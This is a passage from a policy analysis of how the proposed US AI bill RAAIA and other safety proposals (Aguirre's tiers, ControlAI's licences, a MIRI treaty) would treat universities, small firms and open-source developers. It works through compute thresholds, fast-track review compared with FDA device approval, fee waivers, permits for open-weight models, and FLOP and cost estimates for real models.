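This is about one forty-seventh of RAAIA's limit for low-concern systems. At 40 per cent utilisation, the total would be about 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the limit. DeepMind would have had to run the same 32 chips at full speed for more than three and a half years to leave Tier 1.

The result is similar for Aurora, a newer model that Microsoft researchers and their collaborators published in *Nature* in 2025. It has about 1.3 billion parameters, compared with GraphCast's 37 million, and its developers also adapted it to forecast air pollution and ocean waves. Its main training run took about two and a half weeks on 32 Nvidia A100 chips, which have a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second. By the same method, that comes to at most 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The later fine-tuning would have to use more than 60 times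 as much computation as the main run to bring the total to 10^24.

Both models therefore belong in Tier 1, where their makers would not have to file a form or register anything. Green-Lowe was right in practice about weather models like these, but for the wrong reason. The general threshold exempts them, whether or not the draft mentions weather.

Suppose a national weather service trained a much larger model on 2,000 rented chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Training would use about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put the model in Tier 2. The service would need permits, and so have a use for the fast track, only if the model moved up to Tier 3, for instance because the agency considered it to be at the frontier of AI development.

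Chilson could also answer that the agency might later lower the threshold. He describes a "one-way ratchet" that lets the agency's head update the rules but makes them difficult to loosen. This is a reasonable concern for someone planning a model near the threshold, but a remote one for GraphCast, since the agency would have to cut the threshold by a factor of nearly 50 to reach it.

Other uses on the list come much closer to the limit. Large search and social media companies have thousands of chips and a commercial reason to use them for search and recommendation, so they are more likely than weather forecasters to need the fast track. They can also afford lawyers to write a full application. Among small developers, the fast track probably most helps those who adapt a large company's model, but only if the large company's computation counts toward the adapted model's total.

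### A short review for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run an abbreviated review for medical devices since 1976, so there is a long record of what can go wrong with such reviews. The maker of a high-risk device, such as a replacement heart valve, generally has to prove that it is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. The maker of a medium-risk device can usually use the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law, and show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Most low-risk devices, such as tongue depressors, need no application. RAAIA similarly offers a full application, a short one or none, although a 510(k) file is much longer than RAAIA's two-page form.

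The FDA aims to decide applications on the shorter route within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer to answer questions. Including that time, decisions have typically averaged around five months. RAAIA's agency would start with no experience and no earlier decisions to draw on, so a 60-day limit looks ambitious even for simple cases, unless the agency approved short forms almost automatically.

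Quick approval also carries risks. Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, examined 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 in which the FDA thought that a device could cause serious harm or death. Eighty of the devices, or 71 per cent, had come through the shorter 510(k) route, 21 had gone through full approval, and eight had been exempt from review. The recalls show that a regulator can put a device in a middle category and be badly wrong about how much harm it can do. Far more devices take the 510(k) route than go through full approval, so these figures don't show that a 510(k) device is more dangerous than a fully reviewed one.

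One such device was the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip. The FDA cleared it in 2005 without requiring a clinical trial because it resembled earlier products, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 after too many patients needed second operations. Each device cleared this way needs to resemble only some earlier device, which may itself have resembled an older one, so small differences can add up to large ones. The same could happen with fine-tuned models. If one developer adapts a model, a second adapts the result and a third adapts that, each might truthfully report a small change on a short form, yet the last model could behave very differently from the one the agency examined.

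The FDA requires a comparison of technology that RAAIA's list leaves out. A new device must have the same intended use as the old one, and if its technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the difference doesn't raise new kinds of safety questions. An AI fast track could similarly require developers to state what a system is for and how its capabilities differ from those of the nearest model that already has a permit. To keep small differences from adding up over successive approvals, the agency could insist on a comparison with the last model that went through a full review. The shop with its recommendation engine could provide this information in two pages. A developer who had trained a new kind of model from scratch would have nothing to compare it with and would have to file the full application.

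## What relief do universities, small firms and open-source projects get?

Under RAAIA, even universities, start-ups and volunteers would need permits for Tier 3 systems. As thezvi reports it, Section 8(d)(6) exempts research, fast-track and open-source applicants from application fees and adds "support for small business". The bill sets no fee amounts, so nobody can calculate the savings. It would also require the agency to treat open-source systems fairly.

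### The value of a waived fee

The FDA's fees for reviewing medical devices give an idea of the possible range. In fiscal year 2025, it charged $540,783 for a full application and $24,335 for a 510(k), and companies with sales of up to $100 million generally paid a quarter of those amounts.

Thezvi thought any fee large enough to matter would be "outrageous". But if the agency kept its fees low, the fee exemption would be worth very little, because most of the cost of applying is the work of preparing the application. Suppose a university group spends $200,000 on that work, the same invented figure as before. If the fee is $5,000, the exemption saves the group about 2 per cent of the total. If the fee matched the FDA's for a full review, the exemption would save 73 per cent.

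It is also unclear who counts as a research applicant. Commercial laboratories call much of their work research, so the agency would have to decide whether the exemption depends on who the applicant is, what the model is for or whether the results will be public. The phrase "support for small business" is even vaguer. It appears in the clause on fees, so it probably means a discount, but it could also mean staff who help with the forms. A start-up that builds a general-purpose model and sells access to it falls outside all three exemptions, and this phrase is its only basis for getting help with the fee.

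Chilson, in Reason, objected that the agency would live on its own fees and fines and so have a reason to levy them. Free applications would bring the agency work but no money, so it might read "research" narrowly or process those applications last. A 2026 discussion draft in the House of Representatives would instead authorise $100 million a year for the federal AI standards centre from 2027 to 2029, and let the centre collect additional fees from private auditing organisations and large frontier developers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. If only those two groups pay, small developers don't need a fee waiver.

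### What a university would still have to file

A university group that wanted to train a high-concern model on its own machines would pay no application fees under the research exemption. It would still have to file:

- an application for its computing cluster;
- an application for each system it trained;
- an application to possess each set of weights;
- an application to deploy the final version;
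- supporting material for the agency to score, including a plan for liability insurance or some other way of reducing risk, a plan for detecting and reporting incidents, and evidence that the group can forecast its models' capabilities.

Permits add up quickly in research, which often compares several versions of the same thing. If the group tested four training methods on four high-concern models, it would need one hardware permit, four training permits and four permits for the weights. It would have to file nine free applications before publishing anything, unless the agency let it combine them. A second university wanting a copy of the weights would presumably need its own permit to possess them.

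The fee exemption also wouldn't reduce the cost of any audits, insurance or penetration tests (in which hired specialists try to break into the system) that the agency required, because that money goes to other firms. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, gave universities more relief. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that the Act left accredited colleges and universities out of its scope to the extent that they do academic research, so they were exempt from the Act's requirements for that work and not just from a fee.

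Thezvi suggested a middle option, a narrow deployment permit "for research" with looser standards. This would help a university more than free permit applications would. A group that shares a model with 20 named laboratories can keep track of who has it, and poses a smaller risk than a company that sells it to millions of people. A research permit would also suit the bill as drafted, since deployment permits already cover a specific set of users.

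### How the agency would score an applicant

Section 8(e) leaves the scoring rules to the agency, which would also decide what score earns a permit. The agency could require everything on the bill's list of considerations without explanation, but it would have to explain anything it left out. An official who wanted a lighter application for universities would therefore have to justify each omission.

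Section 8(f) lists factors that count for every kind of permit, including the insurance and incident plans, a "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities", and the applicant's resources, abilities, reputation and willingness to carry out its plans. It is reasonable to consider resources, because a company with three employees can't credibly promise to guard a set of weights day and night. Since the wording ties this factor to the applicant's own plans, a small group with a modest plan could in principle score as well as a large company with an elaborate one.

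Newcomers would find it harder to demonstrate a good reputation and accurate forecasting. A company that has trained ten large models can show the agency ten forecasts and how they turned out, but a new company has no record. Universities would probably do well on reputation and badly on resources. A volunteer project might do badly on everything, since it may not have a legal entity that could buy insurance.

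RAAIA gives newcomers one way to build a record, perhaps by accident. If a start-up registered benchmark forecasts for two or three Tier 2 models, and the models then matched those forecasts in the monthly tests, the agency would already have evidence of the start-up's ability to forecast. The bill could also have promised that accurate Tier 2 forecasts would count in full.

The draft also includes safeguards against established companies capturing the agency. Under section 4(b), the agency's senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. Choosing judges at random makes it harder to cultivate a friendly panel, but it also makes the result less predictable, which is worse for a start-up with one application than for a company with a dozen.

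A small applicant would have trouble getting a court to change a scoring rule it thought unfair. Under section 6(i), a court may not weaken or set aside a rule that makes a scoring criterion stricter unless there is clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency exceeded its authority. Few start-ups have the expertise to show that removing a rule would be safe, even if they might be able to show that the rule is wasteful. This is part of the "one-way ratchet" that Chilson criticised. One commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a forum copy of thezvi's review, noted that the agency would have to make formal findings before making permits easier to get, which isn't how regulation usually works.

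### Why the drafters wanted discretion

The drafters give the agency so much power because nobody can tell exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. When the Center for AI Policy introduced itself on the forum LessWrong in 2023, critics complained that its proposed definition of frontier AI would cover academic and hobbyist work. Larsen replied that the Center wanted a "sufficiently inclusive definition" to give the licensing authority power over any model that could be catastrophically risky. He said the agency would actually restrict fewer models than it had the power to control.

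The same reasoning applies to scoring. If the law listed every requirement, a developer could meet them all and still do something reckless that the drafters hadn't thought of. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* makes the related point that an agency can generally revise definitions more easily than a legislature can. Section 6(g) of RAAIA also gives the agency clear authorisation from Congress in advance. Without that, courts may reject an agency's decision on a matter of great importance under the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine.

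Thezvi distrusted the scoring but took this argument seriously. He argued that if officials aren't allowed to consider whether a laboratory is evading the rules or acting unwisely, the rules must be much stricter for everyone to compensate. A small, careful developer might then be worse off under fixed rules than under a sensible official. Thezvi preferred to turn more of the criteria into hard requirements that an applicant could check in advance.

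Clear published standards would help small developers most, because they are least able to absorb a wrong guess about what the agency will accept. The agency could, for example, publish a security standard for storing weights, and any applicant who met it would pass on that criterion. The agency would still need some discretion to judge whether a developer's theory of how capabilities will emerge is good enough, because a published standard can't settle that in the same way.

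A commenter in the 2023 discussion feared that large laboratories would break the rules and pay the fines, while small developers stopped work and waited for permission. RAAIA addresses much of this concern by imposing prison sentences for defying a refusal, since a company can't avoid those by paying.

The greater danger is that officials will use their discretion to reward friends and punish enemies. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes the 2026 export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to all future frontier models. It also writes that the government had acted against the company for trying to negotiate a contract for work on classified systems. Anthropic is one of the biggest developers, so this is evidence of favouritism, but not towards incumbents as a class. RAAIA's appeals would give some protection to developers who can pay for lawyers.

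### Can an open-weight model get a permit?

Section 8(k) is RAAIA's main concession to open source. It requires the agency to consider fairly both the risks of open-source frontier systems and the benefits of voluntary, collaborative and transparent development. One risk is that a system "might be difficult or impossible to remove from the market" after someone discovers that it is dangerous. The section also forbids "automatic determinations", so the agency has to judge each system by all the criteria.

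Thezvi thinks this can't help an open-weight model, because a model judged by all the criteria would be rejected. He counts eight considerations for deployment and argues that an open-weight model must fail five: monitoring and shutting down the system, keeping it out of countries without adequate safety laws, preventing dangerous modifications, tracing it, and showing that it is robustly aligned.

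He is clearly right about monitoring and shutdown. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't delete the copies on other people's machines. Keeping the model out of certain countries is also nearly impossible, because a website can block downloads from a country, but someone elsewhere can post the same file. Thezvi disliked this criterion even for closed models, since he thought a developer with adequate precautions should be able to serve users anywhere.

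Later modifications are almost as difficult. A licence that forbids people to make a model more dangerous can't stop them from doing it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) adds that people can also increase a model's abilities by accident. New ways of prompting it, connecting it to other software or fine-tuning it can bring out capabilities that the developer never saw, and public weights let far more people try. The developer can't test for all of these before release.

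An open-weight developer could earn partial credit for tracing by hiding a statistical fingerprint in the weights, which may help investigators identify the model behind a harmful product. The fingerprint doesn't show who holds copies, and determined users may be able to remove it. How much it counts depends on whether "traceability" means tracing the model or its users.

Thezvi's claim about alignment is the most open to dispute. He reasons that people can fine-tune a model's alignment away, which is true of models that have only learned to refuse dangerous requests. A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons before training models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text.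 They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so the method is far from a complete defence, and it does nothing about a model that pursues goals of its own. But it gives an open-weight developer some evidence to show a panel.

The other three considerations are whether the system could speed up AI research, whether it could survive and spread by itself, and whether it could help with catastrophes such as a biological attack. The answers depend mostly on what the model can do. If all eight considerations counted equally, a model with full marks on these three and nothing on the other five would score 37.5 per cent, and any pass mark of half or more would exclude it. If the agency gave these three 60 per cent of the weight, it would score 60 per cent. RAAIA sets neither the weights nor the pass mark, so failing the other five doesn't settle the result by itself.

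They also can't legally decide the matter if section 8(k) is to have any effect. Nearly every open-weight model fails on shutdown and access for the same reasons. If those failures were always enough for a refusal, the agency would be making the automatic determination that the section forbids. A court would probably expect the agency to explain why the particular model's risks outweighed the benefits of releasing it.

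Thezvi argues more broadly that a high-concern model is by definition too dangerous to give to everyone. But a model can also enter Tier 3 because it is near the frontier and its risks are "not yet fully understood". Further testing might show that it is fairly harmless. Comparable weights might also be available already, in which case another release would add little risk. Larsen used this reasoning in 2023, when he said that regulating models weaker than Llama 2, then the best open-weight model, was relatively unimportant because anyone could use Llama 2 instead. Section 8(k) could make a real difference for models that merely catch up with what the public already has.

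Thezvi is probably right about a model that would be the most capable one available to the public. The Center's view, at least before RAAIA, supports him. In the Center for AI Policy discussion, Larsen said he personally thought that releasing the weights of models at the current frontier was dangerous, and that he wanted to prevent future releases from extending that frontier. He also promised to exempt existing open-source models.

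RAAIA's rules on possessing weights are a bigger obstacle to open release than any of its deployment criteria. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), an essay about a California bill, distinguishes releasing a model, which means making the weights and code available, from deploying it, which means running a system that uses them. On these definitions, a group that only posts weights online hasn't deployed anything and needs no deployment permit. But one of RAAIA's criteria for the permit to possess weights is whether the holder limits access to people with permits of their own. Anyone who publishes the weights fails this test completely, and anyone who downloads them without a permit would be breaking the law.

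Thezvi thought a developer might still be able to share source code or training data. This would help researchers studying how a model works, but few of them could afford to retrain a high-concern model from its code. David Evan Harris, in *How to Regulate Unsecured Open-Source AI*, thinks open-weight systems deserve no exemptions and their developers should be liable for foreseeable misuse. RAAIA comes close to his position on liability, since a defendant could not escape it by pointing out that a system was open source.

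### Would open-source projects have to track their users?

Chilson made a more specific charge in Reason, that open-source projects would have to verify and track the identities of all their users and make sure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". He quoted the last phrase, apparently from the bill, but did not cite a section. The duty may come from section 8(k) itself. Thezvi summarises the rest of that section as a test of whether a system would be acceptable if it were not really open source, and a model available only to people who have proved their identity would not really be open source. The criteria for possessing weights also mention knowing customers' real identities, although thezvi was unsure whether this meant the final users.

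Green-Lowe replied that Chilson "falsely asserts" that the bill would make all open-source projects track their users. He wrote that open-source projects would be exempt from application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly so as not to disadvantage open approaches.

The fee exemption doesn't answer Chilson's charge, since a project can pay no fee and still have to check identities. The fairness clause answers part of it. If the agency has to weigh risks against benefits and may not decide automatically, tracking users is one consideration among several, and Chilson's "must" is too strong. Green-Lowe had a better answer, but he only hinted at it with the word "all". Most open-source projects are in the bottom two tiers, where the developer needs no permit and nobody would ask about users.

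His reply doesn't rebut the charge as it applies to a high-concern open-source project. He didn't deny that checking identities would improve such a project's chances, or explain the phrase about a pro-social interest. A project that refused to check identities would have to hope that its other strengths made up for the lost marks.

Checking might not achieve much either. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later somebody posted them online, and Meta could no longer tell from its applications who had the model. To keep track of every user, a project would have to run the model on its own servers and let people send it requests, and then its weights would no longer be open.

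In its announcement of the 2025 redraft, the Center for AI Policy mentions identity checks only for AI data centres. These would apply to someone who rents many chips, but not to a student who downloads a model and runs it on a laptop. The announcement doesn't mention open-source systems. A company that spent more than $1 billion on an open-weight model would still have to satisfy an auditor, even though users could remove some of its safeguards.

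## How do other safety advocates' plans treat low-risk AI?

Other safety advocates would also exempt some AI, but they disagree widely about how much. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the non-profit Future of Life Institute, would decide which systems to exempt mainly by what they can do. The campaign group ControlAI would require a licence for training runs above 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit of RAAIA's low-concern tier. A team at MIRI would require approval from 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of RAAIA's limit, and ban all training runs above 10^24. None of the three plans designs its exemption specifically for universities or small firms.

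### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to prevent the creation of AI that acts by itself and outperforms people at almost everything. Developers would build more limited tools instead, under what he calls "proportionate oversight". To decide how much oversight a system needs, he counts how many of three properties it has to a high degree. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* define them:

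- Strong autonomy means that a system can carry out long tasks or take complex real-world actions without much human supervision, or that someone could easily adapt it to do so. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 does not.
- Strong generality means that it can do a wide range of things, including tasks nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does not.
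- Strong intelligence means that it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model has to do this across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 qualify, but GPT-4 and Siri do not.

A system with none of these properties belongs in Risk Tier 0 (RT-0), and its developer has no duties in training or deployment. A system with one belongs in RT-1. Its developer can train it freely, but the duties at deployment depend on the system's risk and use. They could include a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, which national authorities would have to approve in each country where people can use the model. If a system has two of the properties, its developer must also register before training. Higher tiers require prior approval or impose a ban.

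In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre gives three examples of the least problematic AI: a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. The chapter doesn't assign them to tiers, but each is strong in exactly one property, which puts it in RT-1 under the test in the appendixes. Their developers might therefore need a government's approval to release them. RT-0 covers only systems that are neither autonomous nor general nor especially good at anything. For example, a program that sorts X-rays less accurately than a radiologist would be in RT-0, but would move to RT-1 once it became as accurate as one.

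The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), published a month before the essay, uses the same five tiers but sets a stricter rule for RT-1. National authorities would audit every RT-1 system before deployment, including by red-teaming, in which testers attack the system both from outside and with access to its inner workings. The institute puts AlphaFold in this tier, along with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could attempt almost anything but made many mistakes.

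The institute wants to avoid "innovation-stifling governmental overreach" and describes the RT-1 requirements as merely qualitative, but they could still be absurd in practice. Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers maintain, uses a small neural network and beats every human player. It is strong only in intelligence, so on a literal reading the volunteers would need a safety audit in every country where someone can download it. Aguirre's later wording is better for them, because an official who can consider risk and use has no reason to worry about chess. But they would depend on the official's judgement, whereas under RAAIA low-concern developers could check a number for themselves.

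Capability is also hard to judge before a system exists. Suppose a university group trains a small language model that it expects to be general but mediocre. If the model turns out to be as good as o3, which the institute places in RT-2, the group should have registered before training began. The standard for strong intelligence is human expertise, which doesn't rise as AI improves, so better training methods will move more cheaply trained models out of RT-1.

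Aguirre makes few concessions to open science. In *How to not build AGI*, another chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he rejects any exemption from safety criteria for open-weight models and tells regulators to assume that people will remove whatever safeguards they can. He would also move an expert virology system to a higher tier, even if it were narrow and could not act on its own. This would affect some university biologists whose models are tiny. He expects start-ups to have at least as much room under his plan as they have now, and argues that companies with AGI would otherwise absorb them, but he doesn't give them lighter duties.

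### Aguirre's use of compute

Aguirre's plan would still require developers to report the computation used in training and running models above 10^25 FLOP, or above 10^18 FLOP per second in operation. The reports would start as quarterly good-faith estimates and become more exact later.

His accounting rules, set out in the appendixes, count the original model's training toward a fine-tuned model's total, along with any computation used to prepare the data. RAAIA's phrase "final training run" leaves open whether the original training counts. Under his rules, a student who fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would start at almost four times the reporting threshold. The burden might be small, since the student could copy Meta's figure and add a trivial amount for the fine-tuning.

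The same rule applies to distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. The total must include the training of both models, so a group that makes a cheap model this way could have to report a very expensive one. However, if a person looks at several trial models and keeps only one, the discarded ones don't count toward the total.

Using little compute is also the easiest way for small developers to avoid strict liability under Aguirre's rules. He would make developers of advanced AI that is autonomous, general and intelligent strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Developers who qualify for one of several "safe harbours" would instead face ordinary liability, under which an injured person generally has to prove fault. One safe harbour covers systems below a compute threshold that is at most a tenth of his caps, so no higher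 than 10^26 FLOP for training. Others cover systems that are weak, narrow or passive.

A developer only has to supply credible estimates of training computation and maximum running speed to use the compute safe harbour. The other safe harbours require it to write a safety case and get an agency or an accredited auditor to approve it. So even though the plan is organised around kinds of AI, a small firm would find it easiest to show that its system is safe by supplying the compute estimates.

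### ControlAI's licences

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in 2024 as a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, starting with national laws and moving on to international institutions. The group still called it its comprehensive policy proposal in ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), a submission to the American government. A brief for governments, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, describes three licences:

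- Developers need a training licence for models that exceed 10^25 FLOP. They must present plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down.
- Cloud companies and data centres need a compute licence if they operate above 10^17 FLOP per second. They must track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- Developers need an application licence to build on a licensed model. Approval is automatic if the application doesn't significantly upgrade the model's capabilities.

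ControlAI's training threshold is generous to small developers. The imaginary laboratory's most ambitious model used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the laboratory could train all three of its models without a training licence. The American and British editions of the brief use the same threshold.

The compute licence reaches much smaller organisations. A data centre would reach the limit with a hundred chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would need almost eight years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so a university could need a licence for its machines even with no realistic chance of training a model that needs one. Princeton University bought 300 Nvidia H100 chips for its researchers in 2024, with a combined peak speed of about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. If ControlAI's limit refers to peak speed, Princeton would be running a licensed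 facility and would have to check the identities of its own staff and students. These checks would be less work for a university than for a cloud company, because a university already knows who its users are, but the hardware tracking would be new.

The application licence could affect far more people. A two-person company that connects a licensed model to a restaurant's booking system would need one, even though it trains nothing, while a laboratory that spends $10 million training its own model may not. Automatic approval should make the licence easy to get, and serves much the same purpose as RAAIA's fast track. The brief doesn't explain what counts as a significant upgrade or who checks. Approval could take seconds if the company decides for itself, but it wouldn't really be automatic if an official had to compare capabilities before and after.

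The brief has no lighter licence for narrow systems. A maker of self-driving cars whose model exceeded 10^25 FLOP would need the same training licence as a maker of chatbots. Below the threshold, both could train without one, but ControlAI would still forbid certain capabilities at any model size, including improving or developing other AI. Academics routinely use AI this way, for instance by having a language model write training examples for a smaller one.

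When a LessWrong reader complained that this ban was too broad, someone replied on the plan's behalf that it applied only to "found systems", meaning AI that comes from mathematical optimisation rather than from human programmers. They said it would leave "most innocuous software untouched". Another reader pointed out that optimisation also produces the weights of ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. The objection is right, because the definition exempts ordinary programs such as accounting software but doesn't separate a dangerous neural network from one built for a student's class project.

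### MIRI's free band

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people keep using existing AI. Training below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval or monitoring. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the coalition's authorities would have to approve and monitor each run. The treaty would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, which is also the upper limit of RAAIA's low-concern tier.

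At $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000, and a single server with eight chips could perform that much computation in 36 days. Teaching and much research on small models could continue below this level, but an ordinary grant could easily pay for a run that needs approval. The imaginary laboratory's first model, which has 3 billion parameters and could go unregistered under RAAIA, would need approval, and its second and third would be illegal.

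Weather-forecasting models would also be close to the approval threshold. GraphCast would have needed approval if its chips had averaged more than about 47 per cent of their peak speed. The thresholds count only computation, so by themselves they make no allowance for models that predict only the weather.

Scher and colleagues set the thresholds this low because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a particularly dangerous model, and they consider a threshold that is too high a much worse mistake than one that is too low. They also note that some models near the frontier in 2025 had used only a little more than 10^24 FLOP, putting the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Better algorithms and data would make a model trained with that much computation more capable by the time a treaty took effect. The parties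 could change the thresholds during negotiations or afterwards.

Because of the same concern about algorithms, the treaty would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. These limits can apply even to academics who train no models. Governments would enforce the limits through legal prohibitions and check compliance by methods such as interviewing researchers and relying on whistleblowers.

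Without a rule of this kind, the compute thresholds would become less effective as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the computation needed for large models fell at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in three years would achieve what takes about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP today. A mathematician who speeds up this process, even working only on paper, could undermine the treaty more than a laboratory that trains one model slightly over the limit.

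The research limits could cover much ordinary machine learning work, although Scher and colleagues call them narrowly targeted. Many papers try to get better results from the same amount of computation, and it is hard to predict which of them will bring superintelligence closer. The ban could also cover a method for training a model across thousands of home computers, because inspectors rely on finding large groups of specialised chips. An exemption based on FLOP does not protect someone who invents such a method. The plan is much more intrusive for theorists than RAAIA, whose permits apply to machines and models.

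The coalition would also locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. A university could therefore be monitored because of the chips it owns, even if all its training runs were too small to need approval.

Merely having enough chips could also draw a regulator's attention under the example regime in Gladstone AI's plan, which uses an 18-month breakout time for matching GPT-4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training computation, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The imaginary laboratory's 1,000 chips would need about 19 months to do that much computation at 40 per cent utilisation, so the regime could leave the laboratory alone, but less than eight months at full speed. On the plan's worst-case assumptions, a regulator would start to worry at roughly 420 chips. The regime would then identify small developers by how few chips they had, regardless of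 how they used them.

### Exempting by compute, system or developer

The plans treat AlphaFold differently. Aguirre estimates that training it took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, or roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP. That is a fiftieth of MIRI's limit for unrestricted training and far below the other plans' limits. The Future of Life Institute would still require a safety audit, because AlphaFold is better than any human at its one task. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 redraft, however, would leave it unregulated because it can do only that task.

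A rule could also depend on who made the system. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that frontier AI rules should apply to companies with certain characteristics, such as a large annual budget for AI research or computation, and put less weight on individual models and uses. Such a rule would almost certainly cover Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold, but it would not cover a university that built an identical program.

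An exemption based on compute is the easiest for a small developer to check before starting work. It does not protect someone with a harmless but large specialised model, and it may not protect someone who adapts a large open-weight model if the compute used to train the original model counts towards the limit. An exemption based on the kind of system can cover a specialised model of any size, but somebody has to judge what the system can do, and that may change during training. An exemption based on the kind of developer covers everything a small group does, including fine-tuning, and does not require the group to predict its results.

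Developer exemptions also differ in whom they protect. The 2025 redraft's $1 billion spending limit would cover universities, start-ups and volunteers. The exemption for accredited colleges in New York's original bill did not cover start-ups or volunteer projects.

Aguirre, ControlAI and MIRI probably avoid developer exemptions because they fear what a system could do, and a sufficiently dangerous model would be just as dangerous in a university. This reasoning is consistent, but it means small developers' protection depends entirely on where the plans set their other thresholds.

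| Plan | What puts a system in the lowest class | What the developer must still do | Academics or small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Future Human, RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Start-ups mentioned, with no exemption |
| Keep the Future Human, RT-1 | Strong in one of the three | Nothing for training; possibly an approved safety case for deployment | Start-ups mentioned, with no exemption |
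| Future of Life Institute, RT-1 | Strong in one of the three | Nothing for training; national safety audits for deployment | Not named |
| ControlAI | Training at or below 10^25 FLOP | Obey the capability bans; get a compute licence for a data centre above 10^17 FLOP per second and an application licence to build on a licensed model | Not named |
| Scher and colleagues | Training below 10^22 FLOP | Obey the research limits; accept monitoring of AI chips | Same thresholds for everyone |

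## How much ordinary AI development is exempt?

RAAIA would exempt nearly all AI models, because few developers use as much as 10^24 FLOP. Most university research uses hundreds of times less. But a few public research projects have crossed the limit, and even a small model can cross it if trained on enough data. RAIA's $1 billion limit would exempt all of these projects and, on one reading, every model whose training cost is publicly known.

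### The price of 10^24 FLOP

An Nvidia H100, the chip used in the earlier examples, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second at 40 per cent utilisation. A single H100 would need 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or nearly 80 years, to reach 10^24 FLOP. At $2 an hour, those roughly 690,000 chip-hours would cost about $1.4 million.

Using newer chips does not change the cost much. Nvidia's B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, so it would need about 309,000 chip-hours at the same utilisation. At an assumed $4 an hour, this would cost $1.2 million. The B200 is cheaper only if its hourly rental price is less than 2.25 times that of an H100.

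The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published figures that can be used to check this estimate. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the usual formula gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek reported 2.79 million chip-hours and a cost of $5.6 million at $2 an hour, or $1.7 million per 10^24 FLOP. That cost excludes earlier research and experiments, which RAAIA would also leave out.

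Reaching the limit cost more when the bill came out. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), a report for the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, puts the cost of 10^23 FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at December 2023 cloud prices, which implies millions of dollars for 10^24.

Universities tend to buy chips rather than rent them. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, priced a machine with four H100s at about $130,000. Twenty of these machines would cost about $2.6 million before electricity and would do slightly more than 10^24 FLOP in a year of continuous use. The university would still own them afterwards.

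### Real models against the limits

Meta's Llama 3 8B and BLOOM would both have been in Tier 1. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. More than a thousand volunteer researchers built BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer in 2022. They trained it on only 366 billion tokens, so it used about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

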